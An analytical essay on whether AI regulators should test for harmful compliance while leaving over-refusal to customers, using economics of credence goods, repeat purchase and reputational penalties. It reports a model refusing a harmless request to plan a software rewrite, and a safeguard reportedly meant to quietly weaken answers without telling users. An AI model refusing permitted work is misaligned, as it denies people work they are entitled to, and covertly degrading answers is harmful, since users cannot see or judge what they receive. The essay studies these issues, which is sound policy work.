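# Which AI errors regulators should test for and which they can leave to customers

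## Two kinds of error and the case for testing only one

Companies that build AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. The models sometimes refuse requests that would have harmed nobody, and sometimes help with requests they should have refused. Government institutes now test models for dangerous behaviour, but they have too little staff, access and time to test for everything. One proposal is for them to test only for the errors that developers have no commercial reason to fix, and leave the rest to customers.

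*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes the refusal of a harmless request. Patro maintains salmon, a program that genomics researchers use to measure gene activity from sequencing data. In June 2026, Patro asked Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released, to plan a rewrite of salmon in a different programming language. The system immediately flagged the request on safety grounds, rejected it, and offered to send it to an older model.

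An image generator makes the opposite mistake when a user asks for a sexual picture of a real person who has not agreed to it, and the generator produces one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, uses such images as its example of harm to third parties. The person in the picture suffers the psychological and social harm.

Patro's case is an over-refusal, in which a model declines, blocks or weakens its answer to a harmless request. Engineers also call it a false positive, because the safeguard signalled a danger that was not there. The image generator's answer is harmful compliance, or a false negative, meaning that a model gives real help with a request it should have declined. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of requests for measuring over-refusal, counts a refusal as a mistake whenever a safe and plausible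 answer was possible. Its examples range from a question about Harry Potter's criminal history to a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. The boundary between over-refusal and harmful compliance is not always obvious, because a thief could ask the shopkeeper's question too.

### How a model comes to refuse

Some of a model's refusals come from its training. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers, some of which are refusals, and on ratings of the model's own answers. The model then has to extend the pattern of refusals to new requests, and it can extend it too far. Bianchi and colleagues, cited by Cui and colleagues, found that adding safety examples made models safer but could also make them reject safe requests that resembled unsafe ones.

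Some developers add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company builds its biology classifier by writing rules that separate allowed from restricted content, producing training examples that follow the rules, and training the classifier on them.

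A classifier of this kind typically scores each request for how suspicious it looks, and the system blocks requests that score above a refusal threshold set by the developer. The user may then get an outright refusal, or the system may pass the request to a less capable model. Anthropic calls the second arrangement a fallback, and it is the one Patro ran into.

The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so a developer can't set a threshold that avoids all errors. One reason is that good and bad purposes often call for the same help. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Another example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who mean harm can also disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

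Sometimes a request does not contain enough information to show whether it is harmful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or for phishing (tricking the recipient into giving away a password). They conclude that controls inside the model will either block useful work or fail to stop determined attackers.

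A threshold set anywhere in the range where the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap will misclassify some requests. Lowering it blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. With a given classifier, a developer can therefore reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, and how much the other increases depends on how far the scores overlap.

Developers sometimes deliberately accept more of one error to reduce the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it thought the misuse of such a model in biology could be catastrophic, and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The company describes a safety margin of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Patro's request may well have fallen within that margin.

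A better classifier can ease the trade-off between the two kinds of error. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. It also checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm. The announcement gives no figure for the harmful requests the new version misses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a narrower safety margin.

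Comparisons between models show the same tension. Cui and colleagues gave 32 models from 2023 and 2024 about 1,000 harmless requests that sounded dangerous and 600 harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two refusal rates ranked the models identically. The researchers chose the harmless requests because several leading models had refused them, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users met a refusal. Newer models in the study generally refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors. The correlation therefore reflects what developers could manage at the time, and better methods may weaken it.

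### Who can test a model

Developers know their models best and can test them before anyone else, but they also gain from a good result. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, treats this as a conflict of interest that is most serious when the test will inform regulation.

Paying customers test a model by using it. Each sees how it handles their own work, and together they try far more requests than any laboratory could. But they do not look for harmful compliance, and a customer who wants harmful help has no reason to report getting it.

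Independent evaluators, such as universities and specialist non-profit organisations, do look for it, but on terms that developers set. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to a model and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats. Safeguards can also limit testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that when Fable 5 came out, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate it because the classifiers blocked some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Thurnherr and colleagues add that evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies have a reason to be lenient with them.

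Government institutes do not depend on the developer for business, and they can use classified information about weapons and attackers. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared testing regimes in nine other industries. Public bodies tended to play a larger role where the risks were high and the information sensitive, though too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient.

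Governments lack testing capacity. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the UK institute's first year of testing, when it often had to finish its work in the short period before a model's release. Its quickest tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, but they give low confidence. Deeper work can take several weeks. In expert red teaming, specialists manually prompt a model to try to get dangerous help from it, and the institute usually tries each scenario only once. It also runs studies comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies show most directly whether a model makes a harmful task easier, but they take too long for the institute to run one in every area of concern.

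This kind of scarcity can determine what a test leaves out. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety benchmark of 43,090 prompts built by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. The benchmark is a one-sided test, meaning that it scores only one of two linked errors. It counts unsafe answers but not refusals of safe requests. Vidgen and colleagues regarded such refusals as a problem and already had harmless prompts that could have revealed them, but they did not have the resources to judge the answers.

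### The principle and its premises

MLCommons ended up with a one-sided test because it lacked money and staff. The proposal would have regulators choose such a test deliberately. They would test only for errors that developers lack a commercial reason to fix, and leave the others to customers. For refusals, they would test for harmful compliance but not over-refusal. Measuring errors that developers would fix anyway gives regulators less time to test for errors that developers would otherwise ignore.

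The principle appears to have no single author. It is an inference from the economics of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller, as when a factory's waste poisons a river that its customers never see. Buyers have little reason to pay more for a product that spares strangers, so sellers have little reason to make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies this reasoning to AI, where many of the possible harms fall on third parties and companies may therefore spend too little on preventing them.

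Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, comes close to this principle while asking where liability insurance can make firms more careful. Trout separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers, such as an injury from a power tool without proper safety features, from accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a leak from an industrial waste site. In the economic literature Trout reviews, market forces encourage care much more in the first case, because customers will pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. The analysis excludes deliberate misuse, however, and harmful compliance usually involves a user who means harm, so applying the distinction to harmful compliance goes beyond Trout's analysis.

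Thurnherr and colleagues are concerned with testing itself. They want government to play a larger part in developing a test when neither AI companies nor private evaluators have good incentives to prevent the risk, and they mention the likelihood and scale of an externality as a common way to set priorities. They do not say that regulators can leave the remaining errors to customers. The AI Security Institute likewise chose its subjects by potential for harm, by where government had something to add, and by whether others were already doing the work. None of this amounts to a claim that customers will correct over-refusal, and the principle needs that claim. Set out in full, it rests on three premises:

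- Customers punish over-refusal.
- Customers do not punish harmful compliance.
- Regulators can test for one error without testing for the other.

The market corrects over-refusal when customers leave or spend less because of it and the developer responds by reducing it. This requires customers who notice the refusal, recognise it as a mistake, have another model to turn to, and whose business is worth more to the developer than the fix would cost. The premise that the market corrects over-refusal is false wherever one of these conditions fails. For example, customers might not have noticed a safeguard in Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic planned to degrade the model's answers subtly when a request seemed aimed at building a competing frontier model. Critics learned of this from page 13 of the document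 that accompanied the release, and Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. Without the disclosure, a user who got a weakened answer might have thought the model was mediocre. The premise also fails when a refusal mainly harms people who never used the model, such as patients waiting for a treatment, because they have no business to take elsewhere.

The claim that customers do not punish harmful compliance is false if customers suffer the harm themselves, or if they leave a developer whose model has hurt someone else. They are more likely to leave if people can trace the harm to the product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars, where a crash damages the maker's reputation immediately, with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the platforms cause. If victims could reliably win damages from developers in court, developers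 would have a commercial reason to prevent harmful compliance whatever their customers thought, and under the principle regulators could then leave that error alone as well.

Measuring the two errors separately is easy. MLCommons measured harmful compliance by sending harmful prompts and counting unsafe answers. But developers respond to tests. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test for harmful compliance, and a developer can improve a model's score just by lowering its refusal threshold. Vidgen and colleagues therefore forbade developers to tune a model to refuse the topics that their benchmark covers. Cui and colleagues added 600 harmful prompts to their test for over-refusal so that a model could not do well by answering everything. A one-sided test could lead developers to block many more harmless requests, so the premise that the errors can be tested separately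 depends on customers punishing over-refusal strongly enough to outweigh the regulator's pressure in the other direction.

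## How customers come to punish an error

The market corrects other errors in the same way as over-refusal. The error has to affect people who pay for the product, and they have to notice it, recognise it as a mistake, blame the right product and have an alternative worth switching to. The developer has to know how to fix the error, and those customers' business has to be worth more to the developer than the fix would cost.

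A biologist who pays for a model might ask it for help planning a harmless experiment and get a refusal. She sees the refusal and knows which product it came from. If a rival model would answer at a similar price, she may switch. If enough subscribers do the same, the developer has a reason to retrain its classifier.

Any one of several changes to this story can stop the correction. If her university pays for the licence and an administrator picks the supplier, she isn't the buyer. If the model gives a vague answer instead of refusing, she may conclude that the question is hard. If she uses the model through a laboratory software package, she may blame the package. If every leading developer blocks the subject, switching between them won't help her. If only one subscriber in ten thousand is a biologist, the developer may accept losing them. And if nobody has found a way to tell her question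 from a dangerous one, the developer can't remove the refusal without also answering dangerous questions.

### The expected penalty

Noticing, blaming and leaving are matters of probability, so they can be multiplied. For each customer who meets an error, the developer's expected loss is

*n* × *a* × *s* × *R*

where *n* is the chance that the customer notices the error, *a* is the chance that a customer who has noticed it blames the right product, *s* is the chance that such a customer then switches, and *R* is the revenue the developer would otherwise have earned from that customer. If *N* customers meet the error and a fix costs *C*, the fix pays for itself when

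*N* × *n* × *a* × *s* × *R* > *C*.

The invented figures below compare an outright refusal with an answer that a safeguard has quietly weakened. They are illustrative, not estimates.

| | Visible refusal | Weakened answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the customer notices | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of blaming the right product | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of switching | 5% | 5% |
| Revenue per customer | $400 | $400 |
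| Expected loss per affected customer | $18.00 | $0.40 |
| Expected loss over 10,000 affected customers | $180,000 | $4,000 |

If each fix costs $50,000, the developer removes the refusal but leaves the weakened answer, even if both do the same damage to the customer's work. About 125,000 customers would have to receive weakened answers before fixing them paid for itself. Even a visible error can go unfixed if too few customers switch because of it. If only 1% of the customers who met the refusal switched, the developer would lose $36,000, which is less than the cost of the fix, and would keep the refusal too.

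Strictly, *R* should be profit, because a developer stops paying for a customer's computing when that customer leaves. A heavy user on a flat-rate plan may cost more to serve than the plan brings in, and in that case the developer loses nothing when the user leaves. The formula also treats customers one at a time, but a customer who leaves can warn others, and a news story can raise the chance of noticing for everyone at once, as the reports about Fable 5's hidden safeguard did.

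### What customers can notice

How likely customers are to notice an error depends on the kind of quality it affects. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which buyers can check before they buy, from experience qualities, which they discover by using the product. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses clothes and wine as examples. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it, but has to taste the wine to judge it.

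Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product. Car repair is a standard case. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a broken-down car that needs only an adjustment to its motor. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the owner can tell that the car runs again, which is an experience quality, but not whether it needed a new engine, which is a credence quality.

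A model's answers divide in much the same way. An outright refusal is an experience quality. The user sees it and knows what the request was for, which makes a mistaken refusal easier to recognise. Some users will still miss the mistake. For example, a person who asks whether two medicines are safe together may take a refusal for prudent advice. Whether an answer left out something useful is a credence quality, because the user never sees the fuller answer. Flattery is also hard to judge, because users may enjoy it.

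Sellers do take advantage of credence qualities. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty recommended treatment anyway, and the number of competing dentists nearby made no difference.

They also describe an experiment in which Schneider arranged undercover visits to car repair garages. The customer told some mechanics that she was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and told others that she was leaving town. Schneider found no evidence that the prospect of repeat business changed how often mechanics did unnecessary work or missed necessary work, but the average diagnosis fee was about 37% lower when the customer might come back. Schneider suggests that mechanics competed on the fee because customers could see it. An AI developer in the same position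 could compete on price or speed without fixing its weakened answers.

Other evidence from garages is more favorable to the market. Rasch and Waibel used undercover checks by the German Automobile Association and found that garages overcharged less where competition was stronger, and more where they cared little about their reputation. In California, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examined vehicle emissions inspections, where the driver learns the result immediately. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

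The California result also shows a weakness in relying on customers to punish errors. The drivers were responding to whether their cars passed, and a driver has little reason to complain about a wrong pass, because other people breathe most of the pollution. A station that wants repeat business therefore gains by being lenient, even when that makes its tests less accurate. AI users who leave over any refusal, justified or not, would put similar pressure on a developer.

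Laboratory markets help explain why competition works in some cases and not in others. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that fraud fell when researchers let buyers of experience goods choose between sellers. In an experimental credence market where sellers were not liable for inadequate service and buyers could not verify what they had received, choice lowered prices and increased trade, but the rate of inadequate service rose from 53% to 73%. Making sellers liable improved the market a great deal. Letting buyers verify which service they had received made little difference, although in theory it should have solved the problem.

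Outside information can help customers who cannot judge quality themselves. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), a field experiment, found that online ratings helped customers find repairers who did appropriate work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews. But customers who researched their own problem and told the repairer what they had learned paid more on average. A published comparison of how often models refuse harmless requests could help AI customers as the ratings helped repair customers. This complicates the principle, because customers may correct some errors only after somebody has tested for them.

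### Leaving and complaining

A customer who has noticed an error and blamed the right product may still stay. The alternatives may make the same error or be worse at other things, and a business that switches may have to rewrite its prompts and reconnect its software. People also put off switching. *Procrastination and Competition Failure* (Andre, Heidhues and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of price competition in which customers procrastinate. In the model, these customers may give up large gains by staying with the provider they first chose, so providers compete only weakly for people who already have one.

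Departures do not always hurt the developer either. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, in which dissatisfied people leave, from voice, in which they complain. *Exit strategies*, a strategy+business article about his ideas, explains that organisations can swap unhappy customers without any of the organisations improving. Suppose three developers all refuse too many harmless requests. If each gains as many annoyed customers from its rivals as it loses to them, none loses revenue. Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about a product are the most likely to leave. They may also be best able to explain what is wrong with it.

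Complaints can make up for some of this. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) argue in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* that customers are more likely to complain when a few firms have most of the business, and they tested the idea on tweets to major US airlines. A complaint can also include details that a cancelled subscription does not. Patro's account of the salmon rewrite gave anyone at Anthropic who read it a specific harmless request to examine.

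The developer then needs to know how to fix the error. It can always raise the refusal threshold, but that lets more harmful requests through. Losing customers gives the developer a reason to look for a more accurate classifier, but it may not find one.

### Why repeat business disciplines a seller

Even customers who notice every error and leave at once may be unable to discipline a seller. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed this with assumptions that strongly favour the customer. In their model, a seller promises high quality, which buyers can check only after paying. Courts do not enforce the promise, and managers do not value honesty for its own sake. But buyers tell one another everything at no cost, so a seller who cheats once can never again charge anyone the high-quality price.

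In a perfectly competitive market, the seller cheats anyway. Competition pushes the price down to the average cost of production, so honest sales earn only a normal return and the seller loses nothing by giving them up, while cheating brings a one-time gain. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality, so nobody supplies the better product.

Klein and Leffler's solution is a price above cost, which gives the seller something to lose. Let *H* be the profit that an honest seller earns in each period, *K* the profit from cheating for a single period, and *r* the interest rate per period. A stream of honest profits that continues indefinitely is worth *H*/*r* today. The cheating profit arrives once, at the end of the first period, and is worth *K*/(1 + *r*). The seller keeps the promise if

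*H*/*r* > *K*/(1 + *r*), which is the same as *K*/*H* < (1 + *r*)/*r*.

At an interest rate of 5% per period, the seller stays honest as long as cheating earns less than 21 times the honest profit.

A period in this model is the time between purchases, so frequent purchases strengthen the customer's position. If the interest rate is 5% a year and customers buy every month, *r* is about 0.4% and the limit rises from 21 to about 246. For a product that people replace every ten years, *r* is about 63% and the limit falls to 2.6. A monthly AI subscription is much closer to the first case.

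The result also depends on buyers knowing whose product they have bought. If they don't, a bad sale reduces future sales for the whole industry, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. This could happen when people use an app that does not name the model behind it. Klein and Leffler add that cheating is more profitable when buyers forget past failures or when new buyers arrive who have not heard about them. A fast-growing market has many such newcomers, but growth also makes future sales more valuable, so a firm has more to lose. Growth could therefore make a developer either more or less tempted to cheat.

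Having more rival developers makes it easier for a customer to leave, but if competition also drives prices down to cost, the developer loses less profit with each departure. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which sellers cheated more under price competition than when the researchers fixed the prices, because lower prices made a good reputation less valuable. Customers of AI models are therefore best protected when they can switch to another developer and their current one still earns a good profit from keeping them.

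MacLeod, in a later survey of how people enforce incomplete contracts, found that how efficient repeat purchase is depends heavily on the kind of good, and that repeat purchase is generally not the best arrangement. Performance pay and better law can often improve on it. Klein and Leffler themselves thought government quality standards might be cheaper where contracts are costly to write and enforce and a seller could gain a lot by cheating. But they also noted that a regulator still has to define good performance in a form it can enforce, and that buyers who would have preferred a cheaper, lower-quality product lose that option.

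At least one regulator has treated repeat purchase as a reason for caution before acting. In a letter to Congress on its policy on deceptive advertising and other sales practices, the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (1983), said it would examine a practice closely before issuing a complaint if the product was inexpensive, frequently bought and easy for consumers to evaluate. It reasoned that sellers of such products want customers to come back, and so have little incentive to mislead them. It did not promise to leave these products alone. An obvious refusal from a cheap monthly subscription comes close to meeting all three conditions, but a quietly weakened answer fails the third because the customer cannot easily evaluate it.

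### Which customers the developer listens to

Klein and Leffler asked whether a seller will deliver the quality it promised. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), Michael Spence asked what quality a firm will choose if it has market power, meaning it can raise its price without losing all its customers.

When such a firm improves its product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, the one on the verge of leaving. If it raises the price by more, that customer leaves. Other customers may value the product far above its price and would stay with or without the improvement. The firm has no reason to consider how much the improvement is worth to them, unless it can charge them separately.

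In symbols, let *P*(*x*, *q*) be the highest price at which *x* customers will buy a product of quality *q*, and let *c*(*x*, *q*) be the cost of supplying them. For a given number of customers, the firm raises quality until

*x* · ∂*P*(*x*, *q*)/∂*q* = ∂*c*/∂*q*.

The left side is what the marginal customer would pay for slightly more quality, multiplied by the number of customers, because everyone pays the same price. The right side is what the extra quality costs. The total benefit to the firm and its customers is greatest when

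∫₀ˣ ∂*P*(*v*, *q*)/∂*q* d*v* = ∂*c*/∂*q*.

The left side is the sum of what each customer would pay for the improvement, from the keenest to the marginal one. The firm therefore supplies too little quality if the marginal customer values an improvement less than the average customer does, and too much if they value it more.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 subscribers who all pay the same price. Nine hundred are casual users close to cancelling, and each would pay an extra 10 cents a month for the model to stop refusing a certain kind of request. The other hundred are biologists who rely on the model for so much else that they will stay regardless, and each would pay an extra $30. Removing the refusal is worth $3,090 a month to the subscribers. But the developer can add only 10 cents to the price without losing the casual users, which brings in $100 a month. If the fix costs $1,000 a month,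 the developer leaves the refusal in place.

The developer could get around this by selling biologists a separate, more expensive plan, if it could reliably identify them. A rival could also build a product for biologists alone. Without either, biologists can complain for years with little effect on revenue. A survey that found widespread annoyance with a refusal would not show whether the market will correct it, because that depends on whether the annoyed customers are close to leaving.

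The developer might also make the opposite mistake and spend more on removing a refusal than the change is worth to its customers as a whole. This could happen if casual users dislike the refusal, for instance of a joke about violence, but committed users rarely meet it. Spence's calculation covers only the firm and its customers, so it leaves out patients who would have benefited from the biologists' work and anyone who might be hurt with the help of a less cautious model.

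### A checklist for any type of error

A regulator can ask the questions below about any error, from a refused request to an invented legal citation. If the answer to any of them is "no", customers alone are unlikely to get the error corrected. Whether regulators should then test for it depends on how much harm it does and whether a test would help. A test can reveal a hidden error, for example, but it can't provide a fix if none exists yet.

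| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the error fall mainly on people who pay for the product or choose the supplier? | Who holds the contract, and how much of the harm reaches outsiders |
| Can they notice it and recognise it as a mistake? | Trials in which users judge faulty answers without seeing the correct ones |
| Can they tell which product caused it? | Whether apps name the model they run on, and whether the developer announces its safeguards |
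| Is there an alternative without the same error, and do customers switch to it? | Error rates of rival models, and cancellations after a safeguard changes |
| Are the affected customers close to leaving, or able to pay separately for a better version? | Cancellation rates for each group of users, and the plans on offer |
| Does the developer lose more profit from the error than a fix would cost? | The number of customers affected, the profit on each, and share prices after similar failures in other industries |
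| Does the developer know how to fix it without making a linked error worse? | Measurements of both errors before and after earlier fixes |

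## Which kinds of misconduct cost firms their customers

Economists have measured how much firms lose when news of their misconduct comes out. Comparing the losses of firms that hurt their own customers with those of firms that hurt strangers gives evidence on two of the principle's premises: that customers punish errors that hurt them, and that they do not punish errors that hurt somebody else.

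### Separating a fine from a lost reputation

When a regulator fines a bank, the bank's shares may fall because the fine costs the company money. Investors may also expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more, which would reduce profits for years. An event study measures the whole fall, and the researcher then subtracts the direct costs to estimate how much of it reflects a damaged reputation.

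Share prices also move with the market, so the researcher first has to estimate what the shares would have done without the news. The standard method uses about a year of earlier trading to find out how closely the firm's shares follow the market. The abnormal return on a given day is then

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*)

where *R* is the return on the firm's shares that day, *M* is the return on the market as a whole, *β* is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and *α* is their usual drift. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns for the few days around the announcement and averages them over many firms, because any one firm's shares move for all sorts of reasons.

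Suppose a firm worth £1 billion loses 4% of its value in three days, when market movements alone would explain a fall of 1%. The abnormal loss is 3%, or £30 million. If the firm pays a £2 million fine and £8 million in compensation, the remaining £20 million is its reputational loss. In other cases the researcher would also subtract damages and the cost of repairs or cleaning up. Because the reputational loss is whatever remains, it can include other costs that investors expect, such as those from lawsuits that nobody has filed yet.

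### Fines on UK financial firms

British cases from the 2000s suit this method unusually well. In the United States, news of an investigation often comes out in stages over several years, and private lawsuits may follow. The UK's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only when it was over and gave the penalty in the same statement, so investors learned about the offence and its legal cost on the same day.

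In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) started with 341 announcements from between January 2001 and January 2011. They dropped cases against individuals and unlisted companies, cases that had leaked, and cases where other news could have moved the share price, which left 40. In 26 of these, the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable products or by giving the market important information late. In the other 14, it had wronged third parties, for example through weak checks against money laundering. The averages below are percentages of the firm's market value.

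| | Wrongs against customers or investors | Wrongs against third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Change in value left after subtracting payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Neither gain in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not found an offence against customers. Their headline result is that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but the ratio for the whole sample is closer to five if compensation counts as part of the penalty.

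There were only 14 third-party cases, and the published figures imply a margin of error of more than two percentage points in either direction, so the study could have missed a real loss of 2%. But the difference between these cases and wrongs against customers and investors was statistically significant. When the researchers restored cases they had dropped, the third-party average stayed near zero, even with 23 cases. The average fall for wrongs against customers and investors shrank to 1.32% in the largest sample, and its significance depended on the statistical test.

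A bigger problem is that the two groups of offences differ in more than their victims. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report trades to the regulator, for which HSBC and UBS paid only £100,000 each. Abbey Life, a Lloyds subsidiary, paid a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation for mis-selling mortgage endowment policies. Investors may have ignored the reporting failures because they were trivial, regardless of who the victims were.

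### Pollution

Pollution makes a better test because the harm to outsiders can be severe. In 1986, a storage tank owned by the energy company Kerr-McGee ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999) explain in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* why customers might not respond to such harm. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, the people who fish downstream suffer, but the quality of the plating doesn't change.

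They also give reasons to expect the opposite. Customers may care about the environment and boycott a polluter. They may infer that a firm that falsifies its pollution records also cuts corners on its products. A waste company with a bad record may find local people less willing to accept its next incinerator.

The data mostly support the first view. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters lost significant market value, but that the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties. A summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, under the same title, gives the details. The researchers collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% on a first report of allegations and 1.58% on formal charges. In cases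 where the researchers had penalty figures, the penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's value, more than the shares had lost. Excluding cases first reported at settlement, they attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but could not distinguish that share from zero.

The losses were larger where the eventual fine or damages were larger, but did not vary with the type of harm. This suggests that investors were estimating what the firm would have to pay and little else. The researchers took their cases from a single newspaper, which probably favoured newsworthy ones. A reputational loss should have been easier to find in such cases, so its absence is more convincing.

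The sample ends before social media and before large funds began screening companies for environmental harm, and either change could have made customers and investors less forgiving. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the original result, then repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. The fall in share value was smaller than before. Fines had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the firms paying them, so the main deterrent had probably weakened.

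### Fraud and product recalls

Karpoff and Lott (1993) studied 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. According to the University of Washington, where Karpoff worked, the firms' shares lost an average of $60.8 million, and fines, restitution and other legal costs made up only 5.5% of that. The researchers attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs. The sample included some offences against outsiders, and Armour and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the reputational losses from those were small and insignificant.

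False accounts cost firms even more. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 cases of financial misrepresentation, in which firms lost 38% of their value on average. The paper subtracted the legal penalties and the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price, and attributed the remaining two-thirds of the loss to damaged reputation. But the main victims of false accounts are investors, and a firm that has deceived them pays more to raise money even if every customer stays. The result therefore shows that people who deal with a firm punish it for cheating them, but it doesn't show that customers do.

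The study described in CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014) compared 168 fraudulent firms with 168 similar firms, measuring whether large customers left after the fraud came to light and how far sales to them fell. The results suggest costs for both the firms and the customers, who have to find another supplier. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, found that reports of customers ending or suspending their dealings with a firm often accompanied allegations of federal crime.

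Product recalls should fit the same pattern, because a defective car endangers the person who bought it. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) examined recalls of drugs and cars and concluded that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls, corrected problems in the data, and found little evidence that the recalls had moved share prices significantly. This may be because car recalls are common and owners get a free repair, so investors have little reason to expect a typical recall to reduce sales. If so, harm to customers produces a reputational loss only if the news also changes what people expect from the firm's next product.

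### Doubts about the pattern

Most of the research that Armour and colleagues reviewed agrees that reputational losses are large when a firm wrongs people it deals with and small when it wrongs outsiders. They mention one partial exception, a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017), which found smaller reputational losses than earlier work. They suggest this study may have included less serious cases.

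Nearly all of this evidence comes from share prices, which reflect what investors expect customers to do, and investors can be wrong. In the UK cases the fall did not reverse over the next ten days, but ten days is too short to learn whether customers left. Part of the fall might also come from profits the firm loses because it has to stop the offence. Armour and colleagues tested for this by comparing offences that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with those that did not, such as careless handling of customers' data. They found no significant difference, although with only 26 cases they could have missed one.

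Heavy fines could also explain why reputational losses are small for some offences. Karpoff told the University of Washington that large, arbitrary increases in criminal penalties "squeeze out reputation as a policer of fraud". If customers expect a big fine to make a firm behave, they have less reason to leave. This explanation is hard to rule out for pollution, where legal penalties were large, but it does not explain the British results. Firms that had wronged third parties paid less in total than firms that had wronged customers or investors, and Armour and colleagues found no significant relationship between the size of a firm's payment and its reputational loss.

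The principle's most serious limitation is that these studies include only detected misconduct. *Corporate Fraud and the Consequences of Securities Class Action Litigation* cites an estimate by Dyck and colleagues (2023) that up to 10% of large US firms commit fraud in any given year. If a firm deciding whether to cheat has a one in ten chance of getting caught, a reputational loss of 2.31% of its value becomes an expected loss of about 0.23%. Fluet and Mungan argue in a theoretical paper that the deterrent weakens even faster than the chance of getting caught falls. When regulators catch few offenders, customers can infer little from a firm's clean record, so the firm loses less if it is caught.

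In the British cases, the regulator had detected the misconduct. Armour and colleagues removed cases that had already reached the press. Investors marked the firms down after an official investigation had found them to have mis-sold a product or misled the market. The study is therefore good evidence that people punish a wrong against themselves once they know about it, but it provides no evidence that they would have found it on their own.

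### What carries over to AI developers

Over-refusal mostly harms customers and harmful compliance mostly harms other people, which roughly matches the two groups of victims in the finance and pollution studies. On that basis, the studies support the principle and suggest that a developer will lose business from over-refusal but little or nothing from harmful compliance unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

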